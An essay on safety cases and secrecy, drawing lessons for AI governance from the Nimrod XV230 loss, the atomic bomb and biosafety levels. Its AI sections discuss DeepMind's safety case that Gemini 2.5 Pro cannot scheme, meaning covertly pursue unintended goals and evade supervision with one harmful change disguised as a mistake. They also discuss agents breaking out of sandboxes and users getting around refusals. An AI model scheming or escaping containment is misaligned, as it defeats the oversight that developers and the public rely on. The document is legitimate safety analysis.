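The argument connects the evidence to the claim, so a reviewer can see what is missing. In this example, leak records show how often the couplings fail, but fuel could also reach the pipe if a tank overflowed, so the engineers would need to test where overflowing fuel goes. The claim covers only patrol flights. If the air force later decides to refuel the aircraft in mid-air, someone has to make the case again.

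### How Nimrod XV230 was lost

The Nimrod was a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft, and XV230 was the first to enter service, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006, XV230 was flying over Helmand province in Afghanistan and had just refuelled in mid-air when a fire started in a bay low in the fuselage. The crew could not reach it, and the bay had no automatic extinguisher. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

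Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss for the government. The executive summary of his 2009 review, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the fire to three design decisions. In about 1969 the manufacturer fitted a hot-air duct close to the fuel tanks. Its successor connected an air-conditioning pack to the hot-air system in about 1979 and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. In 2006 fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ran into the bay, where the duct ignited it.

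The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems, which had taken over the manufacturer's role, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the ministry's project team carried out the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

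BAE's engineers did list the danger of fire from the duct, as Hazard H73, but they left it "open" (unresolved) and "unclassified" (its risk not rated). They left 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, with some, like H73, in both groups. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team then rated H73 as "tolerable". That November, part of the hot-air ducting burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

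BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) acknowledged failings in how the company had applied its own procedures. BAE accepted full responsibility for them and apologised.

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. That record was weaker evidence than it looked. For the first twenty of those years, the Nimrod lacked the permanent refuelling equipment that probably supplied the fuel for the fire, and the RAF began flying it much harder in the late 1990s.

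On paper, the Nimrod's safety case had as many checks as a US submarine. It involved BAE, the ministry's team and QinetiQ, which was supposed to be independent. But QinetiQ never clarified its role, and the ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully. SUBSAFE is strictest about unresolved items, which stop certification. A similar rule might not have led anyone to discover hazard H73, but once engineers had recorded it, the rule would have made it much harder to sign off the aircraft with the hazard still open.

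### What Haddon-Cave recommended

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, lists a dozen common faults in military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote enormous documents about it, giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether the consultants had followed the process, not whether the argument was right. At RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, the crews and engineers had no part in its safety case, and very few knew it existed.

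These faults also occurred outside the armed forces. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints several years earlier, during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was completely ineffective.

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended keeping them, with these changes:

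- The armed forces or their regulator should write the cases themselves instead of leaving the work to industry.
- Mechanics and aircrew should have a major role.
- Each type of aircraft should have one short case for its whole life, owned by the regulator, with a single register of risks.
- The name should change to "Risk Case", so that authors would think about managing risks instead of assuming safety.

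The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to slides by the UK Military Aviation Authority (2014), the regulator it set up in response. The government rejected the new name.

Some of the old thinking may have survived too. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on equipment in service without a safety case says that engineers should already have identified most, and probably all, of the hazards and taken measures against them. It requires a formal record whether or not they have, but anyone who starts by expecting that they have is close to believing that the equipment is safe anyway.

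### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised the method itself in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her best-known objection is that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, which is a form of confirmation bias. In *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on the System Safety Mailing List, Andrew Rae summarised her further worry that a regulator who reads the argument will adopt the same way of thinking and stop acting as an adversary.

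Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, replied in the same thread by asking why, if the bias is so serious, it does not cripple civil aviation, where US regulators authorise designated engineers to approve designs on their behalf. The question is fair, but those engineers mostly check a design against detailed requirements that somebody else wrote. Someone writing a safety case also chooses which claims to make and what would count as evidence for them, so the bias can affect more decisions.

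Other defenders answer different parts of Leveson's criticism. She had written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson reviewed her paper and found this claim unsubstantiated and contrary to published North Sea figures. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject objections that assume engineers write a safety case only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible problem.

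The Nimrod case supports Leveson on this point, but it does not show that the bias is unavoidable, because nobody there seriously tried to prove the aircraft unsafe. This is also why Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases had become self-fulfilling prophecies. The obvious remedy is to give someone the job of trying to prove the system unsafe, as Sandia did when its independent assessors burned and crushed warhead components.

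### Safety cases for AI

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, took its definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-56 and quotes it in full. Khlaaf and West accuse AI developers of changing the meaning of safety terms, but AISI kept the standard's wording here. In 2024 it considered full safety cases impossible for models much more advanced than those of the time, because nobody yet understood how to show that such models were safe. It proposed writing "sketches" of cases instead, to find out what evidence full cases would need.

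*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) was an early and detailed proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI. A developer would write a safety case before a major decision, such as releasing a model. An independent party would review it, and then the company's board or a regulator would decide. The model would be presumed unsafe until the developer showed otherwise. The authors conceded that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

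They illustrated the idea with an imaginary model that anyone with a free account could use. Its developer must show that the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million per year. The developer argues that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. Experts set "red lines" for dangerous abilities, and tests show that the model stays below them. The case allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, plus a limited amount of further training. Beyond those margins, the developer must write a new case.

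The weak part of the sketch is its limit of 1 in 10 million per year. By the rule used for warheads, supporting that limit from experience alone would take 30 million years of operation without a disaster. Ability tests do not measure the probability of a disaster either, so the case depends on the experts having judged correctly where to put the red lines. Buhl and her colleagues did not claim that their sketch would be sufficient for a real model.

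Google DeepMind later published a real argument of this kind for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is operating in.
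- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both statements are true, the model cannot cause severe harm in this way. DeepMind supported the second with tests, which it released for others to use.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months checking DeepMind's safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) praised its clarity and the decision to publish it, but they could not tell exactly what it covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", or said whether the system included the tools and memory that people attach to a model. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

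The reviewers' most important criticism was of the first statement. They looked for cases in which someone had caused great harm without exceptional stealth, and found two in which one bad change got past ordinary checks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

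Only CrowdStrike clearly meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at losses above $1 billion. Both examples were also accidents, so neither shows that a model could plan such harm undetected. But a scheming model might need only one harmful change that looks like a mistake, which requires much less stealth than deceiving its supervisors for months. The criticism shows that the tests, however good, may have measured more stealth than a model would need, but it does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

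### Which Nimrod failures could recur

DeepMind's safety case includes an assumption similar to the belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway. To justify requiring top human stealth, the company claimed that people under normal supervision cannot cause severe harm. It described its evidence as threat modelling and examples, but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph saying that supervision had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company. As with the Nimrod, the company inferred safety from a good record under old conditions. AI agents may work faster than employees, in greater numbers and with fewer people watching.

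Bringing the work in-house, as Haddon-Cave recommended, will not solve this problem. He wanted the people who knew the aircraft to write its safety case. AI developers already write their own safety cases and know their systems, but they are also the people most likely to believe in the product, and they profit from its release. Haddon-Cave balanced the writers' closeness to the aircraft by giving the regulator ownership of the safety case, but few AI safety cases have a comparable owner.

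One way to offset the authors' bias is to have someone else write the opposite case. AISI recommends searching for "countercases", and Barrett's team developed three. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of a similar proposal to review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, because the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But Haddon-Cave's risk case was a safety case under another name, and the UK Military Aviation Authority records only that the government rejected the new name. That decision has no bearing on whether a separate argument that a system is dangerous would be useful.

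Reviewers of AI safety cases could fail because they lack the access and authority that QinetiQ had. QinetiQ had a contract, access to BAE's reports and the authority to withhold its signature, but did not read the reports. Barrett's team read DeepMind's case closely but had no access to the company's unpublished hazard analysis, if there was one, and no power over the release. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case to make any decisions. A useful reviewer would need QinetiQ's access and authority as well as the diligence of Barrett's team. It would also help if the developer could not choose or dismiss the reviewer.

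The most likely failure is probably that nobody uses the safety case, because AI models change so quickly. The current model is safe because it lacks certain abilities, and developers keep trying to improve some of them. Barrett and colleagues therefore want each case to state what behaviour would invalidate it. This would help only if someone at the company regularly checked for that behaviour and could withdraw the model if they found it.

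Feakins and colleagues, safety assurance researchers at the University of York, think the problem starts earlier. AI researchers usually write a safety case for a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. In aviation, engineers argue that an engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. The York researchers warn that unless AI developers do the same, their safety cases could become "paper safety", Haddon-Cave's term for documents that reassure people without protecting them.

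Their criticism is mostly right, though it expects more than AI developers can yet deliver. Engine designers know which choices make a fan blade stronger, but nobody can reliably say which training choices make a model honest. Developers can still record what they did to reduce a danger and why they expected it to work. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory safety cases before frontier training runs continue. That requirement would at least force developers to make their safety argument while they could still change the model. Such a case must rely partly on predictions about abilities the model does not yet have, so developers would need to revise it as training went on.

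SUBSAFE may be a better model than the safety case for keeping AI agents inside a test environment and regaining control if they get out. This is a narrow task, much like keeping water out of a submarine and bringing the vessel back up if it floods. A company could draw a boundary around the sandbox, network connections, passwords and shutdown controls. It could then refuse to run a test until each of these had been checked and the check recorded, and require new checks after every change. The team that wanted the results would not be able to waive a requirement. Because agents, unlike seawater, can search for weaknesses, the checks would have to include people trying to break out.

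## Atomic secrecy and how sensitive AI should be treated

Outsiders can judge whether a system is safe only if its developer shows them the evidence, and some of that evidence could help a thief or a rival. Nuclear scientists and officials faced this conflict from the start. Their decisions about what to keep secret, and the problems secrecy caused them, now matter to the debate over what AI developers should withhold.

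### Szilard's campaign

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The patent neither hid the idea nor interested the military. *New report* (2015), in which the AI safety institute MIRI summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard, finds it unclear which of the two he intended.

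News of fission reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would need each splitting nucleus to release more than one neutron, and Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about whether this happened. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart reports that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" In March their experiments found about two neutrons per fission. Fermi thought secrecy violated scientific morality, but he accepted a majority vote and asked the journal to delay printing.

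Szilard and his friends then proposed a pact to physicists abroad. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, as did a rival group in Washington. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, feared losing credit and funding, and thought a bomb was many years away. They had also read a news release that seemed to show the Americans had already published, though it concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron.

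On 22 April 1939 French physicists published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and official research began in both countries.

A second attempt at secrecy worked better because war had changed people's minds. In 1940 Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can run. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but a senior colleague persuaded him to hold the result back. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, got journals to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which held back the sensitive ones without government involvement. When a team in California discovered plutonium,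 it submitted its results to a journal, but the details weren't published until after the war (Bernstein, in *Secrets*).

Weart thinks the silence about carbon may conceivably have affected the war. German scientists measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. But Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that Soviet physicists published carbon's good qualities in an American journal in 1940, and that the countries that most needed the result apparently missed it. A paper by Fermi would have attracted more attention, so his silence probably helped a little. MIRI similarly thinks the whole secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project, which was far behind for other reasons.

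### Compartments and spies

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project from 1942, divided it into compartments so that workers learned only what their own jobs required. About 500,000 people worked on the project at some point, and most did not know they were helping to make a bomb.

Soviet intelligence got past the compartments by recruiting people who had legitimate access. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed on detailed documents about the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, a machinist, described its explosive lenses. In 1944 the head of the Soviet programme noted that his latest batch of intelligence ran to about 3,000 pages.

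Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes within roughly two months to two years. The shortest delay was for a British report of July 1941, which concluded that a bomb was practical. A spy in London sent Moscow a summary that September. The longest delay was for plutonium, which the Americans isolated in early 1941. The Soviets learned of its value for a bomb in March 1943, almost three years after American physicists first predicted that value in May 1940.

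The British had also sent their report to Washington, where the head of the American uranium committee filed it without showing it to his scientists. The scientists learned of its findings only after a physicist from the British programme flew over to ask why nobody had replied. Soviet intelligence may have had the report's summary slightly before the American scientists did.

Secrecy could give information away. In 1940 Soviet physicists noticed that prominent American names had vanished from the journals and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves published an official account of the project to set limits on what scientists could discuss. The first edition mentioned a reactor problem that he had meant to keep secret, and the second left it out. Soviet readers compared the two line by line, and the missing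 sentence showed them that the problem was important. The bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most valuable secret, that a bomb could be built.

Compartmentalising information also made the project less safe. In his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were storing solutions of enriched uranium without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction. The army had not told them because it thought they did not need to know how a bomb worked. Los Alamos had to send Feynman to explain the danger before staff could make the plant safe.

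### Secret from birth

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress turned wartime secrecy into permanent law. The Act created Restricted Data, a category of information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material in them, and the use of that material to generate energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the category but let private companies use some of the data for nuclear power.

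Most official secrets in the United States become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government releases it. In *'Born Classified'*, the lawyer Goodale (1979) explained that the government could therefore act against a publisher without showing that anyone had classified the information or taken it from an official. It had only to show that the information fitted the definition and that the publisher had reason to believe, as the Act requires, that the data would harm the United States or help a foreign country. In principle, a physicist working alone at home could create a secret that she was forbidden to publish.

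The 1946 Act also stopped most sharing with Britain, whose scientists had helped start the American project. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

### The Progressive case

In February 1979, The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article on how the hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the facts. The author, Howard Morland, said he had used only unclassified sources. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

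In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the judge thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing a hydrogen bomb, though he did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement. Hans Bethe, who had studied whether a bomb could ignite the air, submitted a written statement supporting the government.

Warren then ordered the magazine not to publish the technical parts of the article because of the "disparity of risk". If he stopped the article wrongly, the error could be corrected later, but wrongly allowing it might lead to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

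By June the magazine's lawyers had found out that two secret weapons reports, declassified by mistake, had been on open shelves at the Los Alamos library for several years. The government conceded that one report revealed all three concepts it was trying to protect. Warren kept the order in force. He held that an official error did not put the reports in the public domain, and he could not tell whether any foreign agent had read them.

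In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison published an amateur researcher's letter disclosing the same secret. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared in November. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* regards Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent, but it is a weak one because the appeal court vacated his order, so no higher court has ruled on whether information can be born secret.

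Warren was right that an irreversible mistake deserves more weight. His argument still leaves out a step, because the size of a disaster does not show how much a ban would do to prevent it:

benefit of a ban = (chance of disaster without the ban − chance with it) × harm

If foreign agents had already read the reports at Los Alamos, publication would have added almost no risk, however terrible the harm. Warren partly answered this by finding that Morland's account was more complete than anything else in public. The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan* counted more than 25 publications and broadcasts that had stated at least one of the three concepts without the government acting.

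### What secrecy bought and cost

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Trinity. Earlier that year, American analysts had put the most likely date at mid-1953, as Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, recounts in Asterisk.

Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years. If so, perfect secrecy would have lengthened the gap between the first American and Soviet bomb tests to five or six years. The rest of the delay came mainly from the need to find uranium and build an industry. The head of the Soviet programme thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought his first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. By his estimate, the captured uranium saved about as much time as the lower estimate for all the spying.

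Robichaud makes the same point about later decades. Knowledge of how to build the bomb spread quickly, yet only nine countries have one. He attributes this mainly to most governments deciding they did not want a bomb, but also to controls on enriched uranium and plutonium and pressure from the great powers. Secrecy about designs delayed some countries, but it was not the main barrier.

Atomic secrecy kept information about accidents from some of the people responsible for safety. Bob Peurifoy, who joined Sandia in 1952 and later ran its weapon development, said he had been unaware of many accidents because he had no access to the reports. According to Schlosser's *Command and Control*, more than a thousand weapons were involved in accidents or lesser incidents between 1950 and 1968. When Peurifoy read all the known accident reports after his promotion in 1973, they "scared the hell out of"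 him, and he began pressing the government to repair or retire old weapons. PBS's *The Accident Report* describes the same reaction from Stevens, who ran Sandia's nuclear safety department.

Secrecy about bomb designs was worthwhile because delaying an enemy by even a year mattered in the late 1940s. Keeping accident records from weapon designers was a mistake, because the designers could have learned from them which parts failed in a fire, while an enemy would have learned little about how to build a bomb.

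### Four things an AI developer could restrict

People who ask whether AI should be "open" or "secret" often run together things that need different treatment.

| What a developer might restrict | Closest nuclear control | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | Breit's committee and Restricted Data | Many companies and universities may find the same idea |
| Model weights | Guards around warheads and nuclear material | A thief can copy weights and leave the original in place |
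| Dangerous capabilities | Security clearances and the "need to know" | A company has to judge customers it has never met |
| Incident reports | Accident records kept from designers | The people who need them often work for competitors |

Research ideas are the hardest to contain. Companies already keep many methods private, mostly for commercial reasons, but releasing a product shows competitors that a method works, just as Hiroshima showed other countries that an atomic bomb was possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid the raw reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model and described how it had trained it. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose work on the early nuclear age Hatz reviews, add that secrecy can harm an organisation's own decision-making and destroy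 the trust that cooperation needs. They say it was one reason the Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, lost support.

A law that made AI ideas secret from birth would also apply to students and hobbyists who had never seen a company's work. It would have to define the dangerous ideas, and AI has nothing as distinct as a warhead design. Breit's method is a better model for the rare paper that would clearly help someone cause mass harm. Its authors could keep their claim to the discovery while reviewers delayed publication of the details.

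### Guarding the weights

Weights are easier to protect than ideas because they are particular files on particular machines. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, described 38 ways to attack them and defined five levels of security:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest employees |
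| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND judged that a company would need years of work and government help to reach the fifth of its security levels, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The Soviet effort against Los Alamos was an operation of that kind, and it succeeded even though the US Army was responsible for the laboratory's security.

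In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its model Claude Opus 4, under a scheme loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. The second control works because weights are large. Suppose that a model takes up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second:

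1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days

Anthropic's limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. Such a limit could not have stopped Fuchs, who knew the important facts himself. Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at criminals and other attackers without state backing. The standard did not cover employees working for a foreign government, the route the Soviets used to get into Los Alamos.

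In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, with exceptions for companies from the United States and its close allies. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

The rule was almost the reverse of Restricted Data. It exempted any weights that a developer had published, and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Officials would therefore not have had to guard what was already public. But any developer in the world could have ended the protection of a closed model by publishing a more powerful one.

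### Limiting what users can do

An AI company can keep its model weights secure and still sell answers that help someone build a weapon. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads, built a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. Anthropic reported 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary tests.

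Anthropic needed the agency's help because employees without a clearance may not know which details are Restricted Data, so they cannot easily tell whether a model's output contains any. The agency gave the company a list of warning signs that did not disclose the secrets themselves.

A classifier that is accurate in tests can still raise mostly false alarms when dangerous conversations are rare. For example, if one nuclear conversation in 10,000 were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one (these rates are invented). The company would then need someone to read the flagged conversations, or it would have to refuse many innocent students.

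In 2026 developers also began to restrict their models' strongest hacking abilities to selected customers, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos 5. In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level of cyber danger in its safety rules. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

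This is close to a security clearance combined with a need to know. The head start is useful only if the company picks the right defenders. A small hospital may need the tool as much as a large bank but is less likely to be on the list. The arrangement also depends on the model's refusals, which clever users may get around, and it ends if anyone steals or publishes the weights.

### Incident reports

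Incident reports are the one item in the table that developers should normally publish. If an AI agent escapes from one company's sandbox, engineers at every other company need to know which barrier failed, as Sandia's designers needed to know what happened at Goldsboro.

Some reports of AI accidents contain details that an attacker could use. Software engineers have long handled this problem by telling the maker of a faulty program first and publishing after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. AI companies could also delay publication, while sending the full report immediately to a regulator and to other developers who run similar systems. A company that has had an accident has a motive to call embarrassing details a security risk, so it should not decide alone what to withhold.

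### Four months and four years

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The atomic bomb took four years to spread to a second country. The two figures measure different things, so they are not evidence that AI secrets last one-twelfth as long as atomic ones.

The nuclear interval was the time between one country's first test and another's, and most of it was spent building factories. Epoch's figure is an average over many models. It measures how long developers take to release an open model that matches a closed one on tests of general ability, so an open model could be further behind, or level, at a particular dangerous task, such as designing pathogens. Companies also use their models privately before release, so the closed developers' lead is probably longer than it looks from outside.

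The lag between closed and open models also depends on business decisions. If the leading open developers stopped publishing their models, the lag would grow even though nobody had become better at keeping secrets. An open model that catches up also gives the same capabilities to anyone with enough computers, whereas only one more government had the bomb after the Soviet Union caught up in 1949.

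For public access, a closer nuclear comparison is the 27 years between the first American hydrogen bomb test in 1952 and Morland's article in 1979. Even then, the article gave readers only a description of the bomb.

Epoch's estimate is still useful for judging how much time a limited release provides. Four months may be long enough to repair the worst flaws in widely used software, but it is too short to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

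### Open release and restriction

People who favour publishing a model's weights argue first that outside researchers can then examine the model directly, test it without the developer's permission and repeat experiments after the company has moved on to newer models. A hospital can also run the model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone. Countries that cannot afford to train such models need not depend on a few foreign companies that could raise prices or cut off access.

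They also doubt that restriction stops the right people. American scientists waited for a British report while Moscow read a summary of it. In July 2024 a US Commerce Department agency compared the added risk of open weights with what people could already do using closed models and the internet. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and advised the government to keep monitoring. The agency was assessing much weaker models than those of 2026, but it made the right comparison, which was missing from Warren's reasoning.

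Advocates of restriction reply that publication cannot be undone. A company that discovers a danger in a model it hosts can switch the model off the same day, but it cannot recall published weights or stop users from removing the safeguards. Advocates also argue that restriction is worthwhile even if a foreign government steals a dangerous model, because it still keeps the model from most criminals. The Soviet Union needed a network of agents and years of effort to get the plans for the bomb, and few criminals could do the same.

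They can also meet much of the demand for scrutiny in other ways. A company can give selected researchers deep access to a closed model, and ordinary users can have open models a few months behind the best. But selected researchers depend on the company's goodwill, and companies profit from keeping their models closed, so outsiders have good reason to distrust a company's claim that its model is dangerous when nobody else can check it.

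The decision to publish a model should depend on how much it would add to what attackers can already do. Most models would add little, and openness has real benefits. For a model that would clearly help a novice kill many people, those benefits do not come close to justifying an irreversible release, at least until a defence exists. Developers who withhold a model on safety grounds should have to show outsiders evidence of the danger. They should also have to show evidence that a very capable model does not pose such a danger before they publish it.

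Before issuing his order, Warren offered both sides a panel to settle the dispute, made up of two weapons scientists, two representatives of the media and a senior lawyer, all with access to the secret material. The parties did not take up the offer. The Federation of American Scientists had given him the idea of settling out of court, and warned him that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, would raise the same problem.

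## Biological weapons programmes, biosafety and the limits of inspection

People who work with dangerous germs have to contain both the germs and the knowledge of how to use them. American scientists learned much of what they know about containment from a programme to make biological weapons. The programme began in 1943 at Camp Detrick in Maryland, later renamed Fort Detrick, because the government feared that Germany and Japan were preparing such weapons.

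### How Fort Detrick's safety rules spread

Between 1943 and 1969, workers at Detrick caught 456 infections on the job. Three people died, two of anthrax and one of a viral disease. The Army put the rate at fewer than 10 infections per million hours worked. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year would then have faced a yearly risk of at most

10/1,000,000 × 2,000 = 0.02, or 2 per cent

The Army considered this good for the time. If its total included the hours of clerks and guards, the risk to people who handled germs was higher.

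Arnold Wedum, a physician who ran safety at Detrick for most of the programme, found that routine laboratory work was hazardous because opening a bottle or spinning a tube could throw out droplets too small to see. In American surveys of laboratory infections, fewer than one in five followed a known accident, so telling staff to be more careful would have achieved little. Detrick's engineers built sealed cabinets that staff reached into through gloves. They kept the air pressure in laboratories low, so that air leaked in rather than out, and they filtered or sterilised whatever left the building. Like the remote controls that Los Alamos adopted after Slotin's death, these barriers protected people when someone made a mistake, even one that nobody noticed.

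In 1955 Detrick's safety staff began holding conferences with colleagues from other military sites, and by the mid-1960s were inviting universities and hospitals. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and limited the programme to defence. His advisers thought the weapons unpredictable, and unnecessary for a country with nuclear ones. Poorer enemies could also make them cheaply, so the United States stood to gain if everyone gave them up.

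Laboratories kept using the containment methods after the weapons were gone. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set four levels of physical containment for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. In 1984 the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control published a manual that defined four biosafety levels for laboratories in general. Level 1 is for organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and students can handle them on an open bench. Level 4 is for germs that often kill, can spread through the air and have no vaccine or treatment. Scientists handle them in sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply.

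### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels "loosely" on this scheme in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules about catastrophic risk. It described the levels as follows:

- **ASL-1:** models that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program.
- **ASL-2:** models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are too unreliable to be of much use, such as Anthropic's own Claude 2.
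- **ASL-3:** models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or that show early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.
- **ASL-4 and above:** not yet defined. Anthropic promised to write the tests for ASL-4 before it trained its first ASL-3 model.

Each level had rules for storing a model and for letting people use it. Anthropic treated a model as having a dangerous ability even if bringing it out took further work, provided that work cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. It also promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level.

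Anthropic gradually loosened the scheme. In October 2024 it stopped using the levels to classify models and used them only for groups of safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define each level in advance, arguing that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. Two months later it applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. In the version in force since July, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) survive only as names for existing safeguards. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For more capable models, the policy no longer lists required controls, an approach Anthropic now considers too rigid, and instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make. For example, once a model can replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon, the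 developer should make a strong argument that the model will not make an attack significantly more likely. Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry but does not promise to meet it if other developers do not.

Much of the argument now appears in regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about AI systems with harmful goals of their own on eight numbered claims, much as a safety case would.

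The promise to pause became conditional too. Anthropic now commits to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make a strong safety case and it has to catch up with them. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations. It reasons that if one careful company stops, the least careful ones set the pace.

The history of biological weapons gives some support to that reasoning. Nixon ended the American programme without waiting for other countries, and the Soviet Union expanded its own. But the United States lost little by stopping because it kept its nuclear weapons. Nixon's decision shows that giving up a technology unilaterally is possible when little is lost, which is not much help to an AI company that may lose its business if it pauses alone.

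### Where the comparison with biosafety breaks down

Biologists can usually look up what a germ has done to people and choose a laboratory with suitable precautions. Anthropic, by contrast, acknowledged in 2023 that its higher AI safety levels were for systems that nobody had built, and compared writing the rules to "building the airplane while flying it".

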